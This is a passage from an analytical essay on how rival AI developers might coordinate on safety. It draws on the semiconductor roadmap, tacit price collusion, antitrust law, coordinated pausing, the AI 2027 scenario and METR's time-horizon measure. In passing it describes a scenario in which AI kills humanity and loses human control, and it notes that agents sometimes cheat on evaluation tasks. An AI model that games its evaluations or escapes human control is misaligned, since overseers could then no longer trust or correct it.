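| 2017 | none | 0.0027 |

After a breakthrough, the roadmap's writers roughly halved the 2017 target, but by 2017 their figure was back above the one from 2003. The industry also didn't keep to the roadmap's original rate. Kyu notes that it doubled the number of transistors every two years instead of quadrupling it every three. Over six years, the number grew eightfold instead of sixteenfold.

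On this evidence, shared expectations probably helped firms settle on one of the paces that engineering allowed, but they couldn't make an impossible pace possible. This claim is weaker than calling the roadmaps a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it is still hard to prove because nobody can observe the same industry without its roadmap. Kyu adds that companies with access to the same roadmap had very different results. Japan's share of the market shrank for about thirty years, although its engineers contributed to the international roadmap and were among the best in the world.

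### From three years to two

The clearest change of pace came in the 1990s, when the time between generations fell from three years to two. Flamm estimates what this did to prices by breaking down the cost of a component:

cost per component = (processing cost per area of silicon × area of the chip) / number of components on the chip.

If each generation puts four times as many components on a chip and each component needs half the area, the chip doubles in size. If the processing cost per area stays the same, the cost per component falls to 2/4, or half. Designers of memory chips packed components more cleverly, so each generation of chips was only about 1.4 times larger than the last, and the cost per component fell to 1.4/4, or 35%, of its previous level. The annual fall in cost depends on how long a generation lasts.

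| Time between generations | Chip area doubles | Chip area grows 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 21% a year | 30% a year |
| Two years | 29% a year | 41% a year |

The figure of 30% fits the record well. Quality-adjusted prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell by roughly 30% a year between 1974 and 1995. In the late 1990s they fell by more than 60% a year. The faster cycle would explain a fall of 41% a year, so it accounts for only about a third of the acceleration. Flamm attributes the rest to temporary causes, such as swings in demand, tougher competition and shorter product lives.

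It isn't clear how much the roadmap contributed to the faster cycle. SEMATECH had made shorter intervals a goal in 1992, and the 1997 roadmap planned for a two-year step. Flamm suggests that suppliers may have believed in the faster cycle partly because a large group of chip makers had announced it. But competition from Korean and Taiwanese firms gave American firms reason to hurry anyway. According to the 2013 edition, makers of logic chips, such as microprocessors, started the two-year pace, and memory makers soon followed. The first early generation also arrived while the published timetable still had a three-year cycle, which is evidence against the roadmap being the original cause.

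Comparing the dates in the 1994 roadmap, which Spencer and Seidel reproduce, with the dates Flamm gives for actual introduction shows how far ahead the industry got. (A nanometer is a billionth of a meter.)

| Feature size | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Actual date | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometers | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 180 nanometers | 2001 | 1999 | 2 |
| 130 nanometers | 2004 | 2001 | 3 |

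These figures suggest that firms treated the published dates as targets to beat. Each date marked when the first two companies would reach volume production, so a company that wanted to lead had to be at least that early. Still, this evidence is circumstantial. A forecast can prove too slow without anyone trying to beat it, and firms missed some goals, as the memory-cell targets show. Companies' internal plans from the time would be better evidence of what they were aiming for.

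The industry's response to the 1999 roadmap may be the most informative episode for AI. That edition called for a return to a three-year cycle. Although chip makers had accepted a faster timetable from the same process, they ignored this slower one and introduced the next generation after two years. Any firm that expected its rivals to wait three years could gain by being ready in two.

However, this was not a fair test of restraint. The slower dates may have reflected technical difficulties, and nobody was asking companies to hold back for the public's sake. Chip makers also had no reason to fear a shared disaster if they went too fast. They did have some reason to want a slower pace, because new factories were becoming so expensive, but publishing a slower timetable was not enough to make them adopt it.

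### What carries over to AI safety

Some features of the roadmap would suit AI safety well. Rivals saw one another helping to write it, which gave them something close to common knowledge. They revised it on a fixed schedule, defined its dates by events that outsiders could check, and marked the problems that nobody knew how to solve. An AI safety roadmap could treat the safeguards that developers will need before AI systems can automate AI research in the same way.

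The links between the chip roadmap's targets might be especially useful to copy. When one target moved forward, the requirements that depended on it moved forward automatically. An AI roadmap could link each safeguard to a capability milestone in the same way. If developers later expected automated AI research in 2028 instead of 2030, the deadlines for better security and monitoring would also move up two years, without developers having to renegotiate each one.

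The chip precedent is strongest where AI safety also depends on several kinds of supplier. For example, a developer that wants to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service may need secure chips from one company, a hardened data center from another, and outside experts to test both. Each supplier has more reason to invest if it expects the others to be ready. A roadmap could help them finish at the same time, as it helped the makers of lithography machines and resists.

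Slowing down is a different problem, because frontier developers sell competing products. A resist company gains when a lithography company makes progress, but an AI developer may lose customers when its rival does. Chip makers were direct competitors too, and they kept competing over chips while they cooperated on research. They could cooperate because they bought equipment from many of the same suppliers, and because the research they shared was at an early stage, before they had products to sell.

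The market also enforced the chip roadmap. A manufacturer that fell behind the timetable lost sales, so nobody needed to punish it. But an AI developer that broke a timetable for restraint might gain sales, so developers would need some other reason to trust one another to keep to it.

Physical limits also enforced the chip roadmap, because companies could not make the next generation of chips if nobody could solve the problems marked in red. AI developers could mark a method for controlling a more capable model in red and still build the model, because a missing safeguard doesn't prevent training. A red mark on an AI safety roadmap would therefore have an effect only if companies had decided beforehand to treat it as a reason to stop, or if a government made them.

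Breaches would also be harder to detect. A chip maker that reaches a new generation wants to sell its chips, and its customers and competitors can examine them. An AI developer can train a powerful model and use it internally for months before anyone outside knows. The rule that two companies must reach volume production works for a technology on sale, but it would be a poor trigger for AI safeguards, because by the time two developers had passed a dangerous milestone, it might be too late to prepare.

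Lécuyer's history suggests that a roadmap can attract rivals even if its sponsor has a stake in it. Intel's competitors and suppliers joined one that Intel's chairman had helped to create. But rivals would have more reason to suspect a leading AI company that sponsored a slower pace, because a fast pace only asks them to keep up, which they want to do anyway. Flamm also worried that cooperation among chip companies on the pace of technology could turn into collusion.

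No prominent proposal from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply the chip industry's model to AI safety. The closest counterpart may be the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers subjects such as assessing the risk of losing control of AI and building secure facilities for testing it. Research priorities serve part of a roadmap's purpose because they identify what is missing. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* is a set of seven principles, such as that companies should build AI safely and transparently. A roadmap in the chip industry's sense would go further by listing the safeguards that must be ready by each capability milestone and marking in red those that nobody yet knows how to build.

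## Public numbers, tacit coordination and competition law

The chip makers wrote their timetable together, but other competitors have settled on a common number without meeting or signing anything, usually at their customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion. Each firm keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same. Studies of tacit collusion provide some of the best field evidence that a public focal point can guide rival companies. They also help explain why competition law worries AI developers that want to slow down together.

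### A legal maximum that became the going rate

In the 1980s, most American credit card issuers faced a state ceiling on the interest they could charge. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) tested whether issuers had used these ceilings to collude. According to the working-paper version, well over half of the issuers in their sample charged exactly the maximum.

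Charging the legal maximum rate doesn't by itself prove collusion. Suppose a state caps rates at 18%. An issuer that would charge 20% without the cap has to charge 18% or less. But an issuer that would charge 16% in a competitive market can charge 18% only if its rivals do too. Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to distinguish these two cases, and found that a statistically significant share of issuers matched a ceiling that did not constrain them. This was common in the early 1980s.

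Issuers were more likely to collude when a few of them dominated the market or when costs were high, and less likely when the ceiling was high or demand was strong. One explanation is that issuers collude less when they have more to gain by undercutting the others. High costs and a low ceiling reduce that gain by narrowing the gap between the competitive rate and the ceiling, while strong demand increases it because there is more business to take. If AI developers are similar, they will keep to a public threshold more readily when they give up little by doing so, and strong demand for AI will make even an undemanding threshold harder to keep to.

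Collusion became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the credit card market became national and issuers faced competitors from states with different ceilings. American AI developers could likewise struggle to coordinate around a milestone that companies abroad ignore.

Legislators usually set interest-rate ceilings to protect borrowers, but these ceilings gave lenders a high rate to converge on. A published limit on AI risk could backfire in the same way. If a government announced that it would tolerate a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of disaster, a company that had been aiming for one in ten thousand might relax its target, because it would expect its rivals to aim only for the official limit.

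Laboratory experiments have not reproduced the credit card result. *Collusion through price ceilings?* describes markets designed to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible, but collusion was as rare with a ceiling as without one. Card issuers had years to learn what to expect of each other, which may explain the difference. The credit card model may also have missed some binding ceilings.

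Other field evidence is suggestive. Lewis (2015), in *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations*, found that American stations charge more and change their prices less often in places where more prices end in odd digits, especially 5 or 9. He controlled for other features of these markets, but something he didn't measure could explain both the endings and the high prices.

### How gasoline stations learned to coordinate

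David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), used 15 years of prices from every gas station in Perth, Australia, to trace how a focal point emerged. Stations there must report the next day's prices to the state government, which publishes them. Over about three years, the largest retailer, BP, used price leadership and experiments to establish a pattern in which stations raised their prices on Thursdays and then cut them by two cents a liter each day. Rivals could see BP's price a day ahead and decide whether to follow.

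Rahman (2016), discussing an early version of the study at a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) conference, noted that margins grew by up to 75%. The threat of price wars helped keep the retailers to the pattern, which had been very stable for five years. Rahman added that economists know a lot about how firms carry out tacit collusion but little about how they start it. Starting to coordinate is also the hard part for AI developers that have never slowed down together.

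*Negotiating Coordination*, a later study, documents a slower transition among retailers in Melbourne, who took five years to move from coordinating on focal prices to signaling through price changes. Price wars punished firms that stopped coordinating and showed each firm what its rivals would accept. Margins rose by 30%, and the episode led to a federal antitrust case. The retailers used a private platform to share price information, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*.

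Three years contains about 150 weekly price cycles. If AI developers had four comparable chances a year to test each other's reactions, reaching 150 would take almost 40 years. Developers can also explain themselves in words, which should speed up coordination, but talking to rivals about restraint increases the legal risk.

### What AI developers can't see

Credit card issuers and gasoline retailers had several advantages that AI developers mostly lack.

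| | Credit cards and gasoline | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conduct | Interest rates and pump prices | Releases and published policies, but little of what happens during training or internal use |
| Time to detect a breach | As little as a day | Possibly months or years |
| Repeated play | Frequent price decisions for years | A few major models a year, and some milestones only once |
| Who gains | All the firms, while customers lose | The public and perhaps all the firms, though a leader may lose its advantage |

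The repeated game described earlier shows why slow detection is so damaging to coordination. Suppose a gasoline retailer values a payoff a year from now 10% less than the same payoff today. A dollar of profit tomorrow is then worth more than 99.9 cents today, so undercutting its rivals for a day before they respond is hardly worth a price war.

Suppose each round of the AI game lasts a year, and a developer with the same patience sees a 40% chance that the race will end before the next round. To that developer, the next round is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 times as much as this one. In the earlier example, mutual care required this value to be at least 0.33 if rivals discovered a breach after one round, and at least 0.58 if they needed two. The developer would therefore keep to a safety line that its rivals could check within a year, but would break one that took them two years.

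Focal points should therefore work better for conduct that outsiders can see, such as publishing test results or delaying a release, than for conduct inside a company, such as how quickly it automates its own research.

### When restraint becomes a restraint of trade

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Both require some kind of agreement or concerted action, so a company that independently follows a rival's public price usually breaks neither.

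American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other cooperation under the rule of reason, weighing how much it harms competition against how much it helps. An agreement to hold back new AI models could resemble an agreement to limit output.

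Safety may be a poor defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers that agreed to stop competing on speed might have to rely on the same argument.

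Competition law poses a particular problem for focal points because the steps that create common knowledge can also look like evidence of an agreement. If every developer endorsed one scenario in the same room and promised the same response, each would be more confident about what the others would do, but a plaintiff could also cite the meeting's date, place and participants as evidence.

### Coordinated pausing

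Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a way for developers to stop together when any of them discovers a dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and their deployment, and publishes no related research.
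3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models and related publications.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

Unlike a general moratorium, this scheme takes effect each time a model fails and does not restrict unrelated work. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who runs them.

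| Version | Who tests | How rivals find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Developers publish the results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer tells them | The developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
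| Mutual auditor | A shared auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary version is the closest to a focal point, since published results would give everyone the same cue. Alaga and Schuett like it least, because a company could ignore public pressure when enough money was at stake. They think a mutual auditor offers a good balance between desirability and feasibility, and that governments should eventually make pausing a legal requirement.

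They leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar. They also warn that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back competitors, and that a lagging one might want a pause to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms during a pause and then make a sudden leap when it ends.

To reduce the antitrust risk, Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make independent commitments without discussing them with each other. They also suggest that a developer reporting a dangerous capability avoid mentioning any plan to pause or encouraging others to pause, and that developers avoid retaliating against companies that don't take part. This advice would remove much of what made coordination work among the gasoline retailers, who signaled their plans and fought price wars with firms that didn't cooperate.

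Alaga and Schuett think third parties such as auditors could ease the legal problem, because rivals would not have to communicate directly. That may not be enough, since the Melbourne retailers also shared information through an intermediary and still faced an antitrust case. An auditor that told developers only about failed tests would be safer than one that passed along their rivals' product plans.

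### The dispute over an exemption

In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They were still revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). That month, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would protect two kinds of cooperation from antitrust claims:

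- Companies could share information and help each other with serious AI security risks. These include theft by China and other named countries, weapons development, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce those risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

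A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. A lagging developer that wanted a pause partly to catch up might fail this test. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

The notices would be confidential, which might encourage companies to be frank with the government. But developers outside the agreement would not see them, so companies that wanted others to join them would have to announce the delay themselves.

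Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, who helped develop the proposal, argue for the bill in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They say fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers don't work together more on safety. Companies that want an exemption have an interest in saying this, but one of the article's examples is specific. Chris Meserole, who runs the industry's Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

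Schnabel and Crane cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed a statutory exemption in 2015. Schnabel and Crane doubt that guidance alone would be enough for AI either, because it wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims.

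A private suit soon followed, in September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), it claimed that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The suit doesn't establish that they had an agreement, but the prospect of defending such a case could deter companies from agreeing to slow development.

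Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in negotiations. AI companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that some forms of coordination would need government support.

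The Trump administration was unconvinced by the companies' request and called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The credit card and gasoline studies give these critics some support, because firms in those markets needed very little help to raise their profits using a public number.

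Others think existing law is flexible enough. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have several legal ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said the government should regulate AI developers in advance, because they have shown that they won't put safety first on their own.

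Guidance may be enough for sharing test methods or warnings about dangerous capabilities, where companies can show that they still compete. It seems less adequate for an agreed delay. One of the Chamber's experts objected that regulators would have to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, which the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids. The agencies can say which cases they would bring, but they can't change that precedent. If a government ordered a delay, as in Alaga and Schuett's fourth version, developers would not need to agree on one.

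Without an exemption or an order, a developer can still announce on its own what it will do when a public milestone arrives. The legally safest approach is probably to make a promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do, and not to ask them to follow. But a developer in an assurance game would most like to promise "we will stop if you do", which sounds much more like an offer to form an agreement.

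## Scenarios and milestones AI developers already share

Developers that are wary of bargaining with one another can still refer to accounts of AI's future that are already public. The best-known candidates are the *AI 2027* scenario, the broader expectation that AI will soon automate AI research, and METR's measure of AI ability. Rival developers don't seem to have written any such account together. Political opponents in South Africa wrote something similar together in the early 1990s.

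### Four stories about South Africa

In 1991 South Africa's white minority government was moving towards a settlement with the African National Congress (ANC), and nobody knew how the transition would end. Pieter le Roux of the University of the Western Cape started a project to discuss the possibilities, as the university's *Future options for SA to go public* (1992) records. The participants included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni of the ANC and the businessman Christo Wiese. According to the Daily Maverick, Adam Kahane ran the discussions, with support from Shell and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation.

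The group met for three workshops of three days each at Mont Fleur, a conference center outside Cape Town. Reos Partners, a consultancy that runs such exercises, recounts that they considered many stories about the years from 1992 to 2002 and agreed that four were plausible:

- Ostrich: the white government sticks its head in the sand and there is no negotiated settlement.
- Lame Duck: there is a settlement, but a weak transitional government tries to please everyone and satisfies nobody.
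- Icarus: a popular black government with few constitutional limits spends more than the country can afford, and the economy crashes.
- Flight of the Flamingos: the government adopts sustainable policies, and everyone rises slowly and together.

The Mail & Guardian dates the report to July 1992, and the group presented it to the press at Johannesburg's airport that August.

The evidence that Mont Fleur changed anyone's conduct is weak. The Daily Maverick notes that the Flamingos story anticipated, with some accuracy, the careful budgets and growth of the Mandela and Mbeki years. Manuel later became finance minister and Mboweni ran the central bank, so they could have carried ideas from the workshops into policy. But they may already have favored careful budgets, and the new government had to reassure lenders and investors regardless of the Icarus scenario. Mont Fleur's influence is also hard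 to isolate because South African companies had sponsored other popular scenarios.

The procedure may be more useful to AI developers than the result. People from opposing camps watched one another accept the same four stories, so each could later mention one, such as Icarus, and know how the others would interpret it. However, the stories contained no dates or triggers, and nobody had to commit to any action.

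### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The most famous scenario in AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came from a small group of outsiders now called the AI Futures Project. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story about a fictional American company that automates its own research with a Chinese rival close behind. The group drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. It first wrote a "race" ending, in which AI kills all humans by the middle of 2030, then added a more hopeful "slowdown" branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

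The scenario's first major milestone is AI that can take over coding. Both the milestone and its date have since been revised several times.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest single year for artificial general intelligence, though the authors' median dates are somewhat later |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did |
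| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down |

The December and April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026 the project still thought events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Then METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution to this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a contribution by November. Their methods for estimating when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive now gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

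A focal point has to stay the same long enough for everyone to learn where it is, but honest forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. News coverage made this harder. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the *AI 2027* forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that articles like this contained substantial errors, and the original scenario now carries a note explaining that 2027 was never its authors' median. A developer might therefore know that its rivals had heard of *AI 2027* without knowing which version they had in mind.

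The milestone is also hard to observe from outside a company. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI, even if the humans were the best in the world. A company doesn't have to make that choice, so it could pass the milestone without its rivals noticing, or without being sure itself.

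No frontier developer seems to have publicly adopted the scenario as a basis for its plans. The developers' influence on the scenario is clearer. Kokotajlo and colleagues begin by citing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. A developer that took the scenario as independent support for its own timeline would partly be relying on its own forecast.

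### The automation of AI research

The idea behind *AI 2027* is older and more widely shared than the scenario. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems take over part of AI research, the research goes faster, and it produces better systems that can take over more of the work.

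Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of AI ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so ability would grow without limit within five years unless something stopped it. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the tenth takes about 28 months and growth keeps slowing. Bottlenecks also limit the speedup. If AI makes four-fifths of research work instantaneous, but experiments on scarce chips take up the other fifth, research goes only five times faster.

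Frontier developers openly plan around this account. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Rivals can therefore read in each other's own documents that they take the account seriously, which is not true of *AI 2027*. Employees of several companies also endorsed a version of the account in their joint statement on pacing.

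The event itself is less clearly defined. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who talk about AI timelines may mean the arrival of a particular ability, its effects on the physical world, or the point after which humans can no longer change course. Self-improvement also has no single starting moment, though he thinks it is still useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun. OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision, while the superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures forecasts could replace the humans. Two developers could both promise to act "when AI research is automated" and mean events years apart.

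METR's visit to Anthropic is the best test so far of whether outsiders can observe the event. Over 11 weeks, its staff studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

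Even people with the same documents disagreed about what they implied. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the same report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

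Rivals can't settle for themselves whether self-improvement has begun at another developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Better measurement won't solve this problem, because the evidence most likely to convince a rival that self-improvement has begun may also help that rival speed up its own. An outside assessor can publish a verdict without the evidence, and METR's verdict quickly reached the general press through reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Every developer can therefore assume that the others know the verdict, but not that they believe it.

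The account doesn't call for any particular action. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause. OpenAI says its reasons for building an automated researcher don't make rapid self-improvement desirable, and that whether to proceed should depend on keeping human control and on democratic choices. That is a reason for caution, but a rival couldn't use it to predict what OpenAI would do at any given time.

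### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closest to a common measure because METR, an outside group, applies the same test to competing companies' models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to finish tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

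METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt software, machine learning and security tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
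4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone, and the model usually finishes much faster. A model with that horizon can still fail at some two-hour jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

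METR has measured models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as well as Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. But it publishes time horizons only for public models, and it has skipped some important ones. A measurement usually takes at least one or two weeks. Developers relying on these measurements would therefore learn that a rival's model had crossed a threshold only after its release, perhaps months after the rival began using it internally.

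Developers would also have to agree on how reliable a model must be. In a simple version of METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of h hours succeeds at a task of t hours with probability 1/(1 + t/h). If h is 12, the model has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task and an 80% chance on a three-hour task, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, a developer that stops when its model's 50% horizon reaches 12 hours will stop eight months before an equally advanced developer that waits for the 80% horizon to reach 12 hours.

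The measurements became much less precise as the measured horizons grew longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to over 14 months of growth if the horizon doubles every four months. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

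*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a major update published for METR in November, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks make the measure more relevant to research, but developers can dispute a human judge's opinion more easily than an automatic score.

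A time horizon also doesn't specify what developers should do when a model reaches it. METR (2026) published a list of the measure's limitations by one of its main authors, who thinks the long-run trend matters much more than any one model's score. The author warns against guessing what a horizon of months or years would mean, because the tasks involve no collaboration with people. This is sensible advice for reading a graph, but a threshold depends on the kind of single score that the author tells readers not to trust.

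### The candidates and the five conditions

The table compares the candidates with the five conditions that a shared scenario must meet to work as a focal point for safety.

| Condition | *AI 2027* | Automated AI research | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals know it | Probably | Yes, several plan around it | Yes, METR tests their models |
| Each knows the others know it | Probably, but not which version | Yes, through company documents and the employee statement | Probably, since the scores are public |
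| All can observe the event | No, it depends on what a company would prefer | Only in part, because companies hold the evidence | Yes for released models, but with large errors |
| A definite action goes with it | None at first; its authors now want an industry-wide pause | Each company has its own | None |
| Developers take the action | No joint pause so far | No joint action so far | No action to take |

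The automation of AI research best meets the first two conditions, and METR's measure best meets the third. Combining them might work better than using any one alone. Developers could use the automation scenario to explain why a threshold matters and an outside measure to decide when a model has reached it, but they would still have to specify what to do at that point.

### Do these stories encourage racing?

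A story in which the first company to automate research pulls far ahead gives readers a reason to hurry. This objection is serious because such a story can change payoffs as well as expectations. A reader who now believes that the winner takes the market might value going fast alone at 5 instead of 3. That turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, where a focal point alone can't produce caution.

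*AI 2027* also describes a disaster, and a developer that believes in both the prize and the disaster faces different payoffs. If the danger lowers both developers' payoffs by 3 whenever either is fast, a lone fast developer gets 2, two fast ones get −1 each, and a lone careful one gets −3. Being careful is then the better choice for a developer that is at least 50% sure its rival will be careful, compared with 67% before it read the story. The same scenario could therefore make one executive race and another hold back, depending on which parts they believe. The worrying case is an executive who finds the prize more believable than the danger, and people who have chosen to build AI for a living may lean that way.

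Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy. They also added the slowdown ending and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. These replies address their intentions, but a focal point can form around a prediction that nobody meant as advice.

Their later work addresses the objection more directly. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause and argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. If they are right, the first company to build one would gain much less than the racing story implies. The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and proposals for slowing American developers in August.

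Plenty of evidence shows that AI companies are racing, but little of it shows that scenarios made them do so. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to automate AI research. Two months later, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) noted that the companies were warning of self-improving AI while working to build it. But before *AI 2027* came out, Sam Altman had already written that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence, and the companies had obvious commercial reasons to compete. OpenAI's public target of March 2028 may do more to encourage racing than any outsider's scenario. Chip makers treated the dates in their roadmap as targets to beat, and AI developers could do the same.

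Evidence of influence toward caution is also limited. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, which shows that legislators were willing to listen, but not that they changed any policy. That month Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors. He and the employees who issued the statement both used the automation account, so at least some people inside the companies see it as a reason for restraint.

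### Why a disputed scenario is a weak focal point

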